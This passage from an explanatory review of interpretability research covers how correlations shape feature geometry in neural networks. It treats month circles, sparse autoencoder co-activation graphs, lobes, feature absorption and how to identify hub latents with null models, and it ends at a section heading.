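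In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto and colleagues argue that correlations can make interference between features useful. The toy model's readout of feature $i$ is a signal, $|w_i|^2 f_i$, plus interference from the other features. If those features are unrelated to feature $i$, the interference is noise for the bias and the ReLU to remove, and the signal has to be accurate by itself. But if they tend to be active when feature $i$ is, the interference can supply part of the correct value.

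When two features always have the same strength and share a single dimension, they cancel if they point in opposite directions. If both instead point the same way with length $1/\sqrt{2}$, the network reconstructs them perfectly, because half of each feature's output comes from its own signal and half from the other feature's interference. But when one feature occurs alone, the network outputs half its strength for both.

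The same idea produces a circle for the months of the year. Suppose a text concerns a time of year expressed as an angle $\theta$, and month $k$ is at angle $\theta_k$. Let the strength of month $k$, relative to its average, be $\cos(\theta - \theta_k)$. All twelve strengths then depend on only two numbers, $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, so their covariance matrix, the table of how each pair varies together, has rank 2. A network can store the strengths perfectly in two dimensions by representing the months as vectors spaced evenly around a circle, each with squared length $1/6$. One sixth of each month's recovered strength then comes from its own signal, and five sixths comes from interference from the other eleven months.

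This is an instance of a general result about linear autoencoders, which have no ReLU. Their best solution projects the data onto the $m$ principal components, the directions along which the data vary most. If the covariance has rank $m$ or less, the projection loses no information, and the interference on feature $i$ is exactly $(1 - |w_i|^2) f_i$, which is proportional to the feature itself. Prieto and colleagues point out that this was not possible with the 2022 pairs, because every principal component carried a significant share of the variance, so no small set of components could represent all six features.

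Real data are only approximately low-rank, so some interference remains that does not match the signal. A ReLU autoencoder can combine the two strategies by arranging correlated features so that they reinforce each other and using a negative bias to suppress the remaining interference.

Weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of all squared weights, favours the low-rank solution. In this model, that sum equals the total squared length of the feature directions. Filtering out noise requires a squared length near 1 for each feature, so the total is about $n$, the number of features. The low-rank solution, which projects onto $m$ principal components, has a total of exactly $m$, the number of dimensions. For the twelve months in a plane, the totals are about 12 for filtering and 2 for projection. Both solutions are idealised, and Prieto and colleagues have no complete account of when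 each one wins.

Their experiments with twelve synthetic features show that the arrangement depends on the number of dimensions as well as on correlations. Each example corresponds to a time of year, and features near that time are more likely to be active. The resulting correlations are circular and stay the same as the number of dimensions changes. A ReLU autoencoder arranges the features in a circle when it has fewer than six dimensions and in antipodal pairs when it has six to ten. With twelve dimensions, it gives each feature its own.

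### Words as features

To test the idea on data with realistic correlations and known features, Prieto and colleagues used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They removed common words such as prepositions and treated each of the 10,000 most frequent remaining words as a feature. Each example covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, and a feature is 1 if its word appears anywhere in them and 0 otherwise. They trained the toy model's autoencoder on about 1.6 million of these "bags of words".

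With 200 dimensions, a UMAP of the learned directions showed clusters such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and reappeared when the researchers added weight decay, as expected from the argument about squared length. Two other methods of drawing the map gave similar clusters.

In the data, January appears more often with February and December than with August, and the first two principal components of the twelve month features place them in a circle. An autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions learned directions for the months that also formed a circle. No two of these directions were perpendicular, but a purely linear decoder recovered 98 per cent of the variance in the month features. Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition, meaning that the features overlap but a decoder without a ReLU can still recover them. Recovering features in non-linear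 superposition requires a non-linear decoder.

The 98 per cent shows that the months do not need a ReLU, but it does not measure how much they improve each other's reconstruction, since nearly perpendicular directions would also score highly. Comparing a word on its own with the same word in context is a better test of that. If interference only did harm, the autoencoder would reconstruct every word best when it was the only one in the input. For "Beatles", it recovered almost nothing when the word appeared alone, but more than half of the variance in real text. Interference from related words improved the reconstruction in 81 per cent of the validation examples that contained "Beatles". When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU prevented a false positive.

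"Christmas" behaved similarly. When the word appeared alone, the network reconstructed it at a strength of 0.2 instead of 1, and words such as "December" and "Day" made up part of the difference. If all twelve months were present, their contributions nearly cancelled, so a list of months did not make the network output "Christmas". Words such as "barometric" improved the reconstruction of the rare term "mbar", a unit of air pressure, in every validation example. Because the network relies partly on context for these words, it reconstructs them poorly in unusual surroundings.

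With 800 dimensions and a threshold of half the variance, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and another 4,073 were in non-linear superposition. The remaining 5,405 presumably fell below the threshold with both decoders. These counts don't measure how many words benefit from interference. A very frequent word may pass the linear test because it has a dimension almost to itself, while "Beatles" depends on both helpful neighbours and a ReLU.

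Frequency also affects how long a shape lasts as the network gets wider. The month directions became nearly perpendicular while the rarer Roman numerals still formed an ordered curve. Even words for which the autoencoder recovered less than 30 per cent of the variance formed sensible clusters. A network can therefore place a word near related words before it can represent that word accurately, so a sensible cluster is weak evidence that each feature in it is well represented.

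The results also held for another text collection and for a small two-layer transformer, the type of network behind language models. But Prieto and colleagues trained that transformer to output which words had appeared so far, which is close to the original task. An ordinary language model predicts the next token. "January" and "February" often appear in the same passage but are always separate tokens, so they can interfere constructively only if a single activation vector represents both, for instance as a summary of the preceding text.

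Interference does not always help in language models, either. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) measures how strongly the directions of the concepts in a prompt interfere and uses this to predict which combinations a model is likely to get wrong. Context that usually helps a model can mislead it when familiar concepts appear in an unusual combination.

### Which feature goes where

If correlations shape the arrangement of feature directions, networks trained from different random starting points should learn the same arrangement when the features in their data are strongly correlated. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested this with a small classifier in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. The classifier's input contains evidence for several classes. The network compresses this input into fewer dimensions than there are classes, with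 one feature direction for each class, and then has to identify the class with the most evidence.

The researchers compared three kinds of data. In the first, all inputs were independent. In the second, classes came in pairs whose inputs were active together. In the third, the probability that an input was active followed a cosine around the list of classes, much as the use of some words follows the seasons, so neighbours in the list were often active together. For each kind, they trained ten models and compared all 45 pairs. To compare two models, they listed the cosines between all class directions in each model and calculated the correlation between the two lists. Rotating a model's whole arrangement of directions does not change this correlation, but swapping two classes usually does.

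| Classes and dimensions | Independent | Paired | Cyclic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 classes in 2 dimensions | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 30 classes in 10 dimensions | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| 90 classes in 30 dimensions | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

There are 60 ways to assign six classes to six evenly spaced directions, not counting rotations and reflections. With independent data, no order is favored, but with cyclic correlations, nearly every model learns the same one. The correlations therefore determine which feature gets which direction here, although packing may determine the overall shape.

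The agreement also affected the models' behaviour. The researchers changed inputs slightly so that one model misclassified them, then tried the same changes on another model. These attacks worked on the second model in 5 per cent of cases with independent data, 33 per cent with paired data and 98 per cent with cyclic data.

None of this shows that firing together makes features move closer together. Stevinson and colleagues expected features that often fire together to avoid interfering with each other, and their paired classes became perpendicular. This may differ from the bag-of-words result because the tasks differ. An autoencoder has to reconstruct every active feature, so "December" can help it reconstruct "Christmas". A classifier has to decide which of two active classes is stronger, and interference between them makes this harder.

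Directions can also be similar when the labels never occur together. Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output and found that "cat" was consistently closer to "dog" than to other classes, although each image had only one label. They attribute this to confusion, since the same pairs of classes are hard to tell apart in every model. In a classifier that was pretrained on millions of other images and made almost no errors, the classes were about evenly spaced and their order varied between training runs.

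### Keeping the same company

Two words can have similar directions because they appear together or because they appear with the same other words. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these two causes using word embeddings, simple models that learn one vector per word from counts of which words occur near each other.

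Such a model approximately learns the leading eigenvectors of the table of PMI values between words. An eigenvector of a table is a pattern that the table only rescales, and the leading ones have the largest scale factors. Here is an invented table for the four seasons. Each season scores 1 with itself, 0 with its neighbours and −1 with the opposite season:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & -1 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

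The table's two leading eigenvectors are $(1, 0, -1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0, -1)$, both with scale factor 2. Using each season's entries in the two eigenvectors as its coordinates puts winter at $(1, 0)$, spring at $(0, 1)$, summer at $(-1, 0)$ and autumn at $(0, -1)$. The seasons form a square in calendar order, and the dot product of any two seasons' vectors equals their entry in the table.

Every row of this table is the row above it shifted by one place, because the score depends only on how far apart two seasons are. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry and found that it describes the real counts for months well. The eigenvectors of any cyclic table with this symmetry are sine and cosine waves. The slowest pair of waves usually has the largest scale factor and forms a circle, while the faster waves add ripples in further dimensions. Years do not wrap around, so the same calculation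 gives an open curve. The predicted shapes matched those in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the internal representations of a large language model.

The symmetry weakens the objection that a table of correlations explains nothing. For the months, each correlation depends only on the interval between the two months, and the shape can be calculated from that single function.

The researchers then took a table of co-occurrences for 25,000 words and set the co-occurrences of months with each other to zero. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months (excluding "May", which has other meanings) on a circle in the right order. This is because the months' co-occurrences with other seasonal words still contain information about their order. "Ski" appears more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" appears more with "August". Adding a handful of highly seasonal words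 to the months was enough to restore the order, but adding the number words "one" to "seventeen" was not.

In the mathematical model behind this result, a hidden variable, the time of year, raises or lowers the frequency of many words at once. Its effect on the leading eigenvectors grows with the number of seasonal words, so deleting the 144 entries for pairs of months has little effect. In these models, January and February can therefore point in similar directions even if they never occur together, as long as they occur with enough of the same words.

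Karkada and colleagues prove their results only for word embeddings, but language models also use context. When a prompt made clear that "May" was a month, the circle became rounder from layer to layer, which a fixed table of word counts cannot explain.

### Circles that a computation needs

Circles also appear in networks whose data contain no such correlations. Prieto and colleagues explain them by distinguishing presence-coding from value-coding features. A presence-coding feature records whether something, such as the word "cat", is present, and a linear classifier can detect it. A value-coding feature records a number, such as a latitude or the cosine of an angle, which a linear formula can recover from the activation vector. Two value-coding features are enough to produce a map when they encode latitude and longitude, or a circle when they encode $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, even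 if their directions are perpendicular and they do not interfere.

Prieto and colleagues trained two small networks to show this. One added integers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The other was given two of the 1,000 largest cities in the United States and predicted which of eight compass directions one was in from the other. Each pair of integers or cities appeared only once in the data, so no integer or city appeared more often with some partners than with others.

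Both networks nevertheless learned ordered arrangements, because these make the tasks easy. Addition modulo 113 becomes a rotation if each integer is an angle on a circle, and

$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$$

allows a network to calculate the new position from the old ones. Comparing two cities requires only the subtraction of their coordinates. A linear probe, a linear formula fitted to the learned vectors of some cities, predicted the coordinates of other cities with an $R^2$ of 0.98.

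An ablation, which removes part of a representation to see what the network loses, gave causal evidence. Keeping only the value-coding directions and replacing more than 90 per cent of the dimensions with their average lowered accuracy from 98 to 93 per cent for cities and from 100 to 94 per cent for addition. Removing only the value-coding directions lowered it to 22 per cent for cities and 3 per cent for addition.

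Treating features as directions with strengths suits presence-coding features better than features that encode a value such as a cosine. Doubling a presence-coding feature makes it more strongly present, whereas doubling a cosine changes the angle or produces an impossible value. A circle alone does not show which kind of feature produced it. In the bag-of-words autoencoder, twelve presence-coding month features formed a circle because of their correlations, even though the network never had to calculate with dates.

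Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the features' arrangement matches their co-activation. This check works for the modular-addition network, where there is no co-activation to match. It cannot settle the case of months in a large language model, because a circle would match the cyclic correlations between months in text, but the model could also use it to count forward through the calendar.

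In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) examined that case by asking Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model represents the months on a circle at the token that names the month. If it answered by rotating around that circle, the circle should also appear at the last token of the question, where the model combines the month with the interval in layer 18. The researchers could not reliably find a month circle there until layers 22 to 25, after the model had computed the answer.

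Feucht and colleagues found that the model does ordinary addition in layer 18. To find the month six months after August, it treats August as 8, calculates 6 + 8 = 14 and later converts 14 into February. To test this, they copied the part of the activation vector that holds the sum from one question to another. Copying it from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model tend to answer "February". Copying it from the August question into an addition problem made the model tend to answer 14, or sometimes 114, but never a month. The model also kept 9 and 21 apart at this stage, although both lead to September, whereas a calculation on a twelve-month circle could not distinguish them.

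To add intervals, the model uses circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, rather than the month circle, which matches the calendar and the correlations in text. Just 28 neurons in layer 18 do this addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Changing the positions on the decimal circles moved the model's answers towards the month for the new sum, though the researchers had to make the change ten times stronger than normal. The month circle may still serve other purposes, since these experiments cover only questions about adding intervals.

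## Which groups of features fire together in language models?

Months can have similar directions because they appear with the same seasonal words. The same reasoning applies to a whole dictionary of latents. For example, many latents should be active in computer programs but inactive in novels, and those latents should form a group. To find such groups, researchers build a co-activation graph, where each latent is a node and the weight of each link measures how strongly two latents fire together. A clustering algorithm then divides the nodes into groups.

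### From firings to clusters

Li and colleagues built their graph from Gemma-2-2b, a small open language model from Google. Their autoencoder had about 16,000 latents, with an average of 41 active per token. It was trained on activations from layer 12 of the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output.

They ran 50,000 documents from The Pile, a public collection of text, through the model, using up to 1,024 tokens from each. They counted co-activation in blocks of 256 tokens, so the usual four counts for each pair of latents are counts of blocks rather than tokens. An affinity measure combines the four counts into one number per pair. The numbers for all pairs form a square table that represents the same graph.

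Besides phi, Jaccard similarity and the overlap coefficient, Li and colleagues tried the Dice score, which is twice the joint count divided by the sum of the two latents' own counts, and simple matching, which is the share of blocks on which two latents agree. The choice matters because simple matching barely distinguishes rare latents that tend to fire together from those that never do. Latents with base rates of 1 and 2 per cent agree on 97 per cent of blocks if they never fire together, because both are usually silent, and on 98 per cent if they fire together 25 times as often as chance predicts. The couplings of an Ising model could serve as another measure.

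Spectral clustering then looks for groups in the table. Here is an invented example with four latents, for "def", "return", "she" and "said". The affinity is 0.4 within the first two and within the last two, and 0.1 otherwise:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.4 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.4 & 1 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 1 & 0.4 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.4 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The algorithm first rescales the entries so that latents with many strong links do not dominate, which makes no difference here because all rows have the same sum. It then finds the leading eigenvectors. The first, $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, does not separate the latents, and the second, $(1, 1, -1, -1)$, separates the two code latents from the two storytelling ones. For $k$ clusters, the algorithm uses each latent's entries in the first $k$ eigenvectors as coordinates and groups latents whose coordinates are close together.

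The clustering method always returns as many clusters as the researcher requests, even if the data contain none. The researcher therefore needs to check the clusters with a test that does not depend on the firing counts.

### Lobes

When Li and colleagues set the number of clusters to two, one cluster was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose cluster split into one for short messages and dialogue and another for scientific papers. To label the clusters, they ran 10,000 documents of known type through the model and recorded which cluster had the largest share of its latents active in each block of text. They call the clusters "lobes", after the brain regions that specialise in tasks such as speech.

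The algorithm did not use the decoder directions, so the researchers could test whether latents in the same lobe also point in similar directions. They clustered the latents again, this time by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, and compared the two sets of clusters with adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical clusters. They also trained a linear classifier on 80 per cent of the latents to predict a latent's lobe from its decoder direction, and tested it on the rest.

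The null model for the first test shuffled the labels of the direction-based clusters, and the real score was 954 standard deviations above the shuffled scores. The null model for the second test replaced the decoder directions with random ones, and the real accuracy was 74 standard deviations higher. Lobes based on phi matched the directions best on both tests.

These figures show that the match is not due to chance, but they don't measure how close it is. With 16,384 latents and two equal lobes, scores from shuffled labels would have a standard deviation of about 0.00006, so a score 954 standard deviations above chance could be as low as 0.06.

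Both null models also remove every connection between firing and direction, so comparing the data with them cannot show which explanation for that connection is correct. The genre of a document may be a hidden variable, like the time of year in Karkada and colleagues' model. The autoencoder may also contribute, because an activation vector that excites one latent tends to excite others with similar directions. Li and colleagues say they have not explained why the structure forms.

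### Crystals and galaxies

Li and colleagues studied three scales, and the lobes belong to the middle one. At the smallest scale, they looked for "crystals", sets of four vectors in which the step from $a$ to $b$ is parallel to the step from $c$ to $d$. If the steps have equal length, the four points form a parallelogram, as "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" are supposed to do. Otherwise, they form a trapezoid. For example, the step from Austria to Vienna might be in the same direction as the step from Switzerland to Bern.

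They clustered the differences between pairs of decoder directions, expecting one cluster for each relation, but found "mostly noise". They then tried Gemma-2-2b's own activation vectors for pairs of words with known relations. Pairs with the same relation formed poor parallelograms there too, partly because the main direction of variation in the earliest layer was word length, which differs greatly between words such as "Switzerland" and "Bern".

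The word pairs formed much tighter clusters after the researchers used linear discriminant analysis to keep only the directions that best separate labelled groups. Some of the improvement comes from the method itself, because it uses the relation labels to choose those directions. The researchers report no comparison with shuffled labels, which would show how much.

At the largest scale, the "galaxy" is the cloud formed by all decoder directions. The variances of its principal components fell as a power of their rank, whereas they would be nearly equal under the null model, a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction. The exponent was −0.47 in layer 12, −0.24 in layer 0 and −0.25 in layer 24. At these rates, the hundredth component has 11 per cent of the first component's variance in layer 12 and 33 per cent in layer 0. The cloud was also more clustered than a normal distribution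 with the same variances, especially in the middle layers.

A round cloud is easy to rule out, since many related latents for some topics are enough to make a dictionary uneven. The crystal and galaxy measurements use no data on firing, so they do not provide direct evidence about co-activation.

Li and colleagues call the three names "playful analogies". The names distinguish three scales and suggest methods, but they don't explain what produces the structure at each scale. Atoms form crystals because a regular arrangement lowers their energy, and gravity holds galaxies together, but nothing in the measurements corresponds to either. The suggested methods also don't always work for features. Astronomers often measure clustering with correlation functions, but these are awkward in so many dimensions, so the researchers estimated entropy instead.

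### Groups on a single token

Blocks of 256 tokens are long enough for latents to form groups by topic. Clarke and colleagues counted co-activation on single tokens and found much smaller groups. They weighted each link between latents by Jaccard similarity, then removed weak links until no connected group had more than 200 latents, a limit they chose. In Gemma-2-2b, they also had to exclude special tokens, because many latents fired together on the marker that opens each text.

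One of their groups in Gemma-2-2b fires on the word "of" in phrases about quantities. It includes a latent for "some of" and another for "all of", and both are active on "most of". Their relative strength varies with the phrase's meaning, with the "some of" latent stronger in "many of" and the "all of" latent stronger in "almost all of".

A group in GPT-2 Small has one latent for each day of the week and an eighth that fires alongside any of the others when the day's token has no space before it. Viewed apart from the group, the eighth looks like a second latent for Tuesday. Another group responds to "how". Its latents for questions and for degree ("how difficult this is") are both active in ambiguous phrases such as "how I train you".

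In these examples, the combination of latents carries information that is hard to see in any one of them. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) tests this idea more generally by comparing texts by their sets of active latents. The overlap between these sets reflected human judgements about concepts, but less well than cosine similarity did. When the researchers changed the meaning of a text in controlled ways, the set of active latents did not change to match. These sets also leave out how strongly each latent is active, which mattered in the "some of" example.

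### Changing what a group does

A correlation between latents does not show that the model uses them together. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore switched groups of latents off and on. An earlier version, *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, covered only questions about countries.

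They built a separate graph for each prompt. In a typical prompt, they gave the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia and then asked for the capital of China. At each layer of Gemma 2 2B, they kept every latent that was among the five most active on at least one token. They linked two latents in adjacent layers if their activities across the prompt correlated above 0.9. Finally, they removed latents that fire on more than 1 per cent of tokens in general text and divided the remaining graph into connected components.

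Such a prompt has only about 30 tokens, so the correlation threshold of 0.9 is easier to meet than it seems. Two latents that fire only on "China" have a correlation of 1. A component may therefore be little more than a list of latents in successive layers that respond to the same word.

Deng and colleagues ablated each component and measured how much the model's prediction changed. Usually only two or three components had a large effect. From these, they hand-picked components to represent each country and each relation, such as "capital of". When they ablated the China component, the model still predicted capitals, but its top answer changed from Beijing to Madrid, followed by Warsaw and Rome. When they ablated the capital component, words such as "China" became more likely.

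They then ablated one component and amplified another to steer the model towards a different answer. For example, when they replaced the China component with the Nigeria component in a question about China's language, the model answered "English". The next table shows how often this worked when they changed the concept (a country or a word), the relation or both.

| Task | Concept | Relation | Both |
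|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The country components were more selective than the verb components. Ablating a country component left answers about other countries intact and lowered translation accuracy only to 93 per cent, while ablating the verb components lowered accuracy on all three tasks to between 63 and 73 per cent. Eight of the ten country components began in the first layer, while most relation components lay in the last quarter to half of the model.

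Unlike the match between lobes and directions, the interventions show that these latents affect the answer. But grouping latents by co-activation may not be why the interventions work. For the country questions, using only the most influential latent succeeded 83 per cent of the time for concepts, 83 per cent for relations and 75 per cent for both. The components did better, but they also contained more latents, so the improvement could come from the grouping, the extra latents or both.

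It is also unclear how many features a component contains. The residual stream carries much of its content from one layer to the next, so a single feature can appear in many layers and activate a different latent in each. Some of a component's latents may therefore represent the same feature, found by several autoencoders, rather than different features that fire together.

### Groups without an autoencoder

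Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, found groups in a language model without using latents at all. They took 780,000 tokens with their preceding text and measured how the parts of Pythia-14M, a very small open model, would respond if each token became slightly more common in that context. Their measure is the susceptibility

$$\chi_{xy}^C = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C(w),\ \ell_{xy}(w) - L(w)\big].$$

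Here $\ell_{xy}(w)$ is the model's loss on token $y$ after context $x$ when its weights are $w$, and $L(w)$ is its average loss. $\phi_C(w)$ is defined for one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. The researchers estimated the covariance by sampling many sets of weights close to the trained ones. Each token then has one susceptibility for each head, and tokens with similar susceptibilities across the heads form a cluster.

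The analysis produced 510 clusters. Asterisks used for multiplication are in different clusters from asterisks used for formatting, and several letters used as variables after a multiplication sign share a cluster. The clusters therefore reflect how a token is used as well as which token it is.

Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with latents from Pythia-70M, a larger model of the same family. They counted a cluster as matched if some latent was unusually active on its tokens and much less active on those of other clusters, and 259 clusters (51 per cent) met this test. They warn against reading too much into this figure, because their method assigns each token to one cluster, whereas several latents are usually active on a token.

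These clusters also group tokens rather than latents, so a match does not mean that several latents fire together. A match does support the individual latents, because a method that examines the weights found the same patterns as one that reconstructs activation vectors. However, both models learned from the same text, and the shared patterns may just be prominent in it.

The comparison with spectroscopy has more mathematical support than the terms "lobe" and "galaxy". Gordon and colleagues treat the table of next-token probabilities as a matrix and decompose it into modes, which are patterns in which certain contexts favour certain continuations. They show that a token's susceptibilities are a sum of the model's responses to these modes, weighted by how strongly each mode explains that token. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore cluster together. But nobody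 knows the full table of probabilities for real text, so the link between a particular cluster and a particular mode remains a hypothesis.

### How the autoencoder shapes the groups

Clarke and colleagues compared autoencoders with 768 to 49,152 latents on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. In the larger autoencoders, latents fired together less often and formed smaller clusters. The researchers found this reassuring because it suggests that latents in larger autoencoders are easier to interpret on their own.

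However, some of this decline comes from feature splitting, in which a larger autoencoder replaces one latent with several narrower ones. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of separate latents for words that start with a lowercase and an uppercase L. Suppose a mathematics latent and a formula latent each fire on 200 tokens and share 100 of them. Their Jaccard similarity is 100/300, or 0.33. If the mathematics latent splits into algebra and geometry latents that each fire on 100 tokens and each share 50 with the formula latent, the similarity of each to the formula latent is only 50/250, or 0.2. PMI stays the same. A link can therefore fall below a Jaccard threshold without any change in the language model.

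Absorption, the failure seen in the toy experiment with parent and child features, can remove a link altogether. Chanin and colleagues found it in all of the several hundred language-model autoencoders they tested. In one for Gemma-2-2b, a latent for words that start with S fired on most such words but not on "short". A latent for "short" fired instead, and its decoder direction included a small part of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating this latent strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter, but the effect was no longer significant once the researchers had removed that small part from the latent.

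The sparsity penalty can favour combining two features that fire together into one latent. Suppose the features have perpendicular directions and are both present with strength 1. Two separate latents with decoder directions of length one have a total activity of 2. A single latent that points halfway between them reconstructs the same vector with an activity of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, which reduces the penalty by about 30 per cent. If one feature never occurs without the other, the autoencoder can use the combined latent whenever that feature occurs.

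In a group of Gemma-2-2b latents for number words, the latent that responds most to "one" points in a similar direction to the others but rarely fires with them. Clarke and colleagues suspect that absorption is the reason.

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* calculates how much co-occurrence a training method can tolerate. In its model of the data, $n$ is the number of distinct features that a layer encodes. For every pair of features, the paper considers how often one is present when the other is, and requires that

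$$\max_{i \neq j} P(\text{feature } j \mid \text{feature } i) \ll \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The paper proves that, under this and several other conditions, a simplified version of its training method recovers every feature. For the 256 features in the paper's synthetic data, this limit was 1/16, or about 6 per cent, and recovery dropped at about that point. With 16,384 features, the limit would be 0.8 per cent.

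Nobody knows $n$ for a real language model, and other training methods may work with more co-occurrence. But the condition must hold even for the most closely linked pair of features, so one pair like "dog" and "animal" is enough to break it. The guarantee therefore does not hold for the features that researchers most want to find in a co-activation graph.

Latents that are easy to interpret may reveal little about what a model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They used a language model to describe what activates each latent, then tested whether the description could predict which tokens activate it. In many settings, the descriptions worked about as well for the random copies as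 for the trained models.

The latents still differed in the range of tokens they responded to. Those from the random copies tended to respond to one token or a few at every layer. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features.

The result from Heap and colleagues suggests a better null model for the lobes, although they did not build co-activation graphs. Latents for "def" and "return" would fire in the same blocks of code even in a random network, because programmers use both words, so clusters based on firing could appear without any training. But if the token embeddings were also random, the latents' directions would be unlikely to match those clusters. Repeating the lobe tests on a randomised copy of Gemma-2-2b would show how much of the match depends on what the model has learned.

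## What makes a feature a hub?

Some latents in a co-activation graph have links to nearly every group. Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, credit Clarke and colleagues with finding "hub-and-spoke subgraphs", in which one latent connects many others. The usual way to identify a hub is to add up the weights of all its links. If $A_{ij}$ is the weight of the link between latents $i$ and $j$, the total link strength of latent $i$ is

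$$s_i = \sum_{j \neq i} A_{ij},$$

and a hub is a latent whose total is far above those of most others. There is no agreed cut-off, and the result depends on which measure of co-activation supplies the weights.

### The heavy-body picture

In a gravitational model of co-activation, a hub would be a heavy body that attracts other latents, which implies that they fire partly because the hub does. *Information Gravity* (2025) applies gravity to language models, but to describe how they select tokens, not which latents fire together.

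Raw co-firing counts resemble Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses. If two latents with base rates $p_i$ and $p_j$ fire independently on $N$ tokens, they should fire together on $N p_i p_j$ of them. Base rate takes the place of mass, and the formula fits perfectly even though neither latent affects the other.

Suppose latent A fires on 30 per cent of 10,000 tokens and latents B and C each fire on 1 per cent, all independently. The next table gives the expected values.

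| Measure | A and B | B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Shared tokens | 30 | 1 |
| Overlap coefficient | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.0098 | 0.0050 |
| Phi | 0 | 0 |
| PMI (bits) | 0 | 0 |

By raw counts, A's links are 30 times as strong as the link between B and C. With 1,000 rare latents like B and C, A would have a total link strength of 30,000, and each rare latent would have 1,029. A is a hub only because it fires often, since phi, PMI and mutual information (how much knowing one latent's state tells you about the other's, on average) are zero for every pair.

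Clarke and colleagues chose Jaccard similarity because a few latents in their data were active on very many tokens. In this example, Jaccard similarity reduces A's advantage from a factor of 30 to a factor of two, but even a factor of two can matter if a researcher keeps only each latent's strongest links. With enough data, A would be the strongest neighbour of all 1,000 rare latents and so have 1,000 links.

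Winnicki and colleagues filter the latents before building a graph from only the strongest Jaccard links. They studied a biology textbook and used textbooks on world history and geology for comparison. They removed latents that respond to punctuation, formatting or general textbook language because these are active in all three. Filtering makes the graph easier to read, but it cannot show whether a removed latent was merely frequent or had a function that many others relied on.

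### A null model that keeps the base rates

A null model can show how much of a latent's link strength comes from its base rate. The firing data form a table with one row per token and one column per latent. Shuffling each column separately leaves every base rate unchanged but destroys any relation between latents. The researcher rebuilds the graph from the shuffled table, repeats this many times and compares each latent's real total with its shuffled totals. For raw counts, the average shuffled total is

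$$N p_i \sum_{j \neq i} p_j .$$

A's total of 30,000 is exactly this average, so it would no longer count as a hub.

The null model also helps avoid the opposite error, overlooking a real hub because it fires often. If B never fires without A, their phi is only 0.15 and their PMI only 1.7 bits, the highest values possible at these base rates. But they share 100 tokens, while the null model predicts 30 with a standard deviation of 4.6, so the link is about 15 standard deviations above chance.

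Shuffling each column is not always enough, because some tokens activate many more latents than others. Suppose all firing happens on half of the tokens, and latents fire independently within that half. Every pair then shares twice as many tokens as the null model predicts. A and B share 60 instead of 30, while B and C share 2 instead of 1. The excess is 30 tokens for A and B and 1 for B and C, again a 30-fold difference, so A still looks like a hub after the correction.

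A stricter null model also preserves the number of active latents on each token. It takes two tokens, one where A fires but B doesn't and one where B fires but A doesn't, and swaps A and B between them. Repeating this with many pairs changes which latents fire together, but not how many tokens each latent fires on or how many latents fire on each token. TopK autoencoders avoid the problem of varying numbers of active latents because they activate the same number on every token.

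Conditional probabilities are unreliable for very rare latents, so *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) drops latents active on fewer than 20 of the 500,000 images it uses to build graphs of parent and child latents. The same method usually produces an empty graph for autoencoders that pick latents one at a time, like the one built by Costa, Fel and colleagues. A parent latent that is a hub in one dictionary may therefore have no links in another, even though the network is the same.

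A hub can also create links between other latents. Suppose B and C fire only when A does, each on a tenth of A's tokens and independently of each other on those tokens. Over the whole text, B and C still fire together 3.3 times as often as chance predicts. A forum post, *Preliminary results on building graphs from SAEs*, points out that neither correlations nor cosines capture such conditional dependence. It proposes a precision graph, which links two latents only if they remain related after accounting for all the others. In this example, A would keep its links to B and C, but the link between B and C would disappear. An Ising model separates these effects in a similar way, using fields to absorb the firing rates and couplings to capture the remaining pairwise relations.

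### Dense latents

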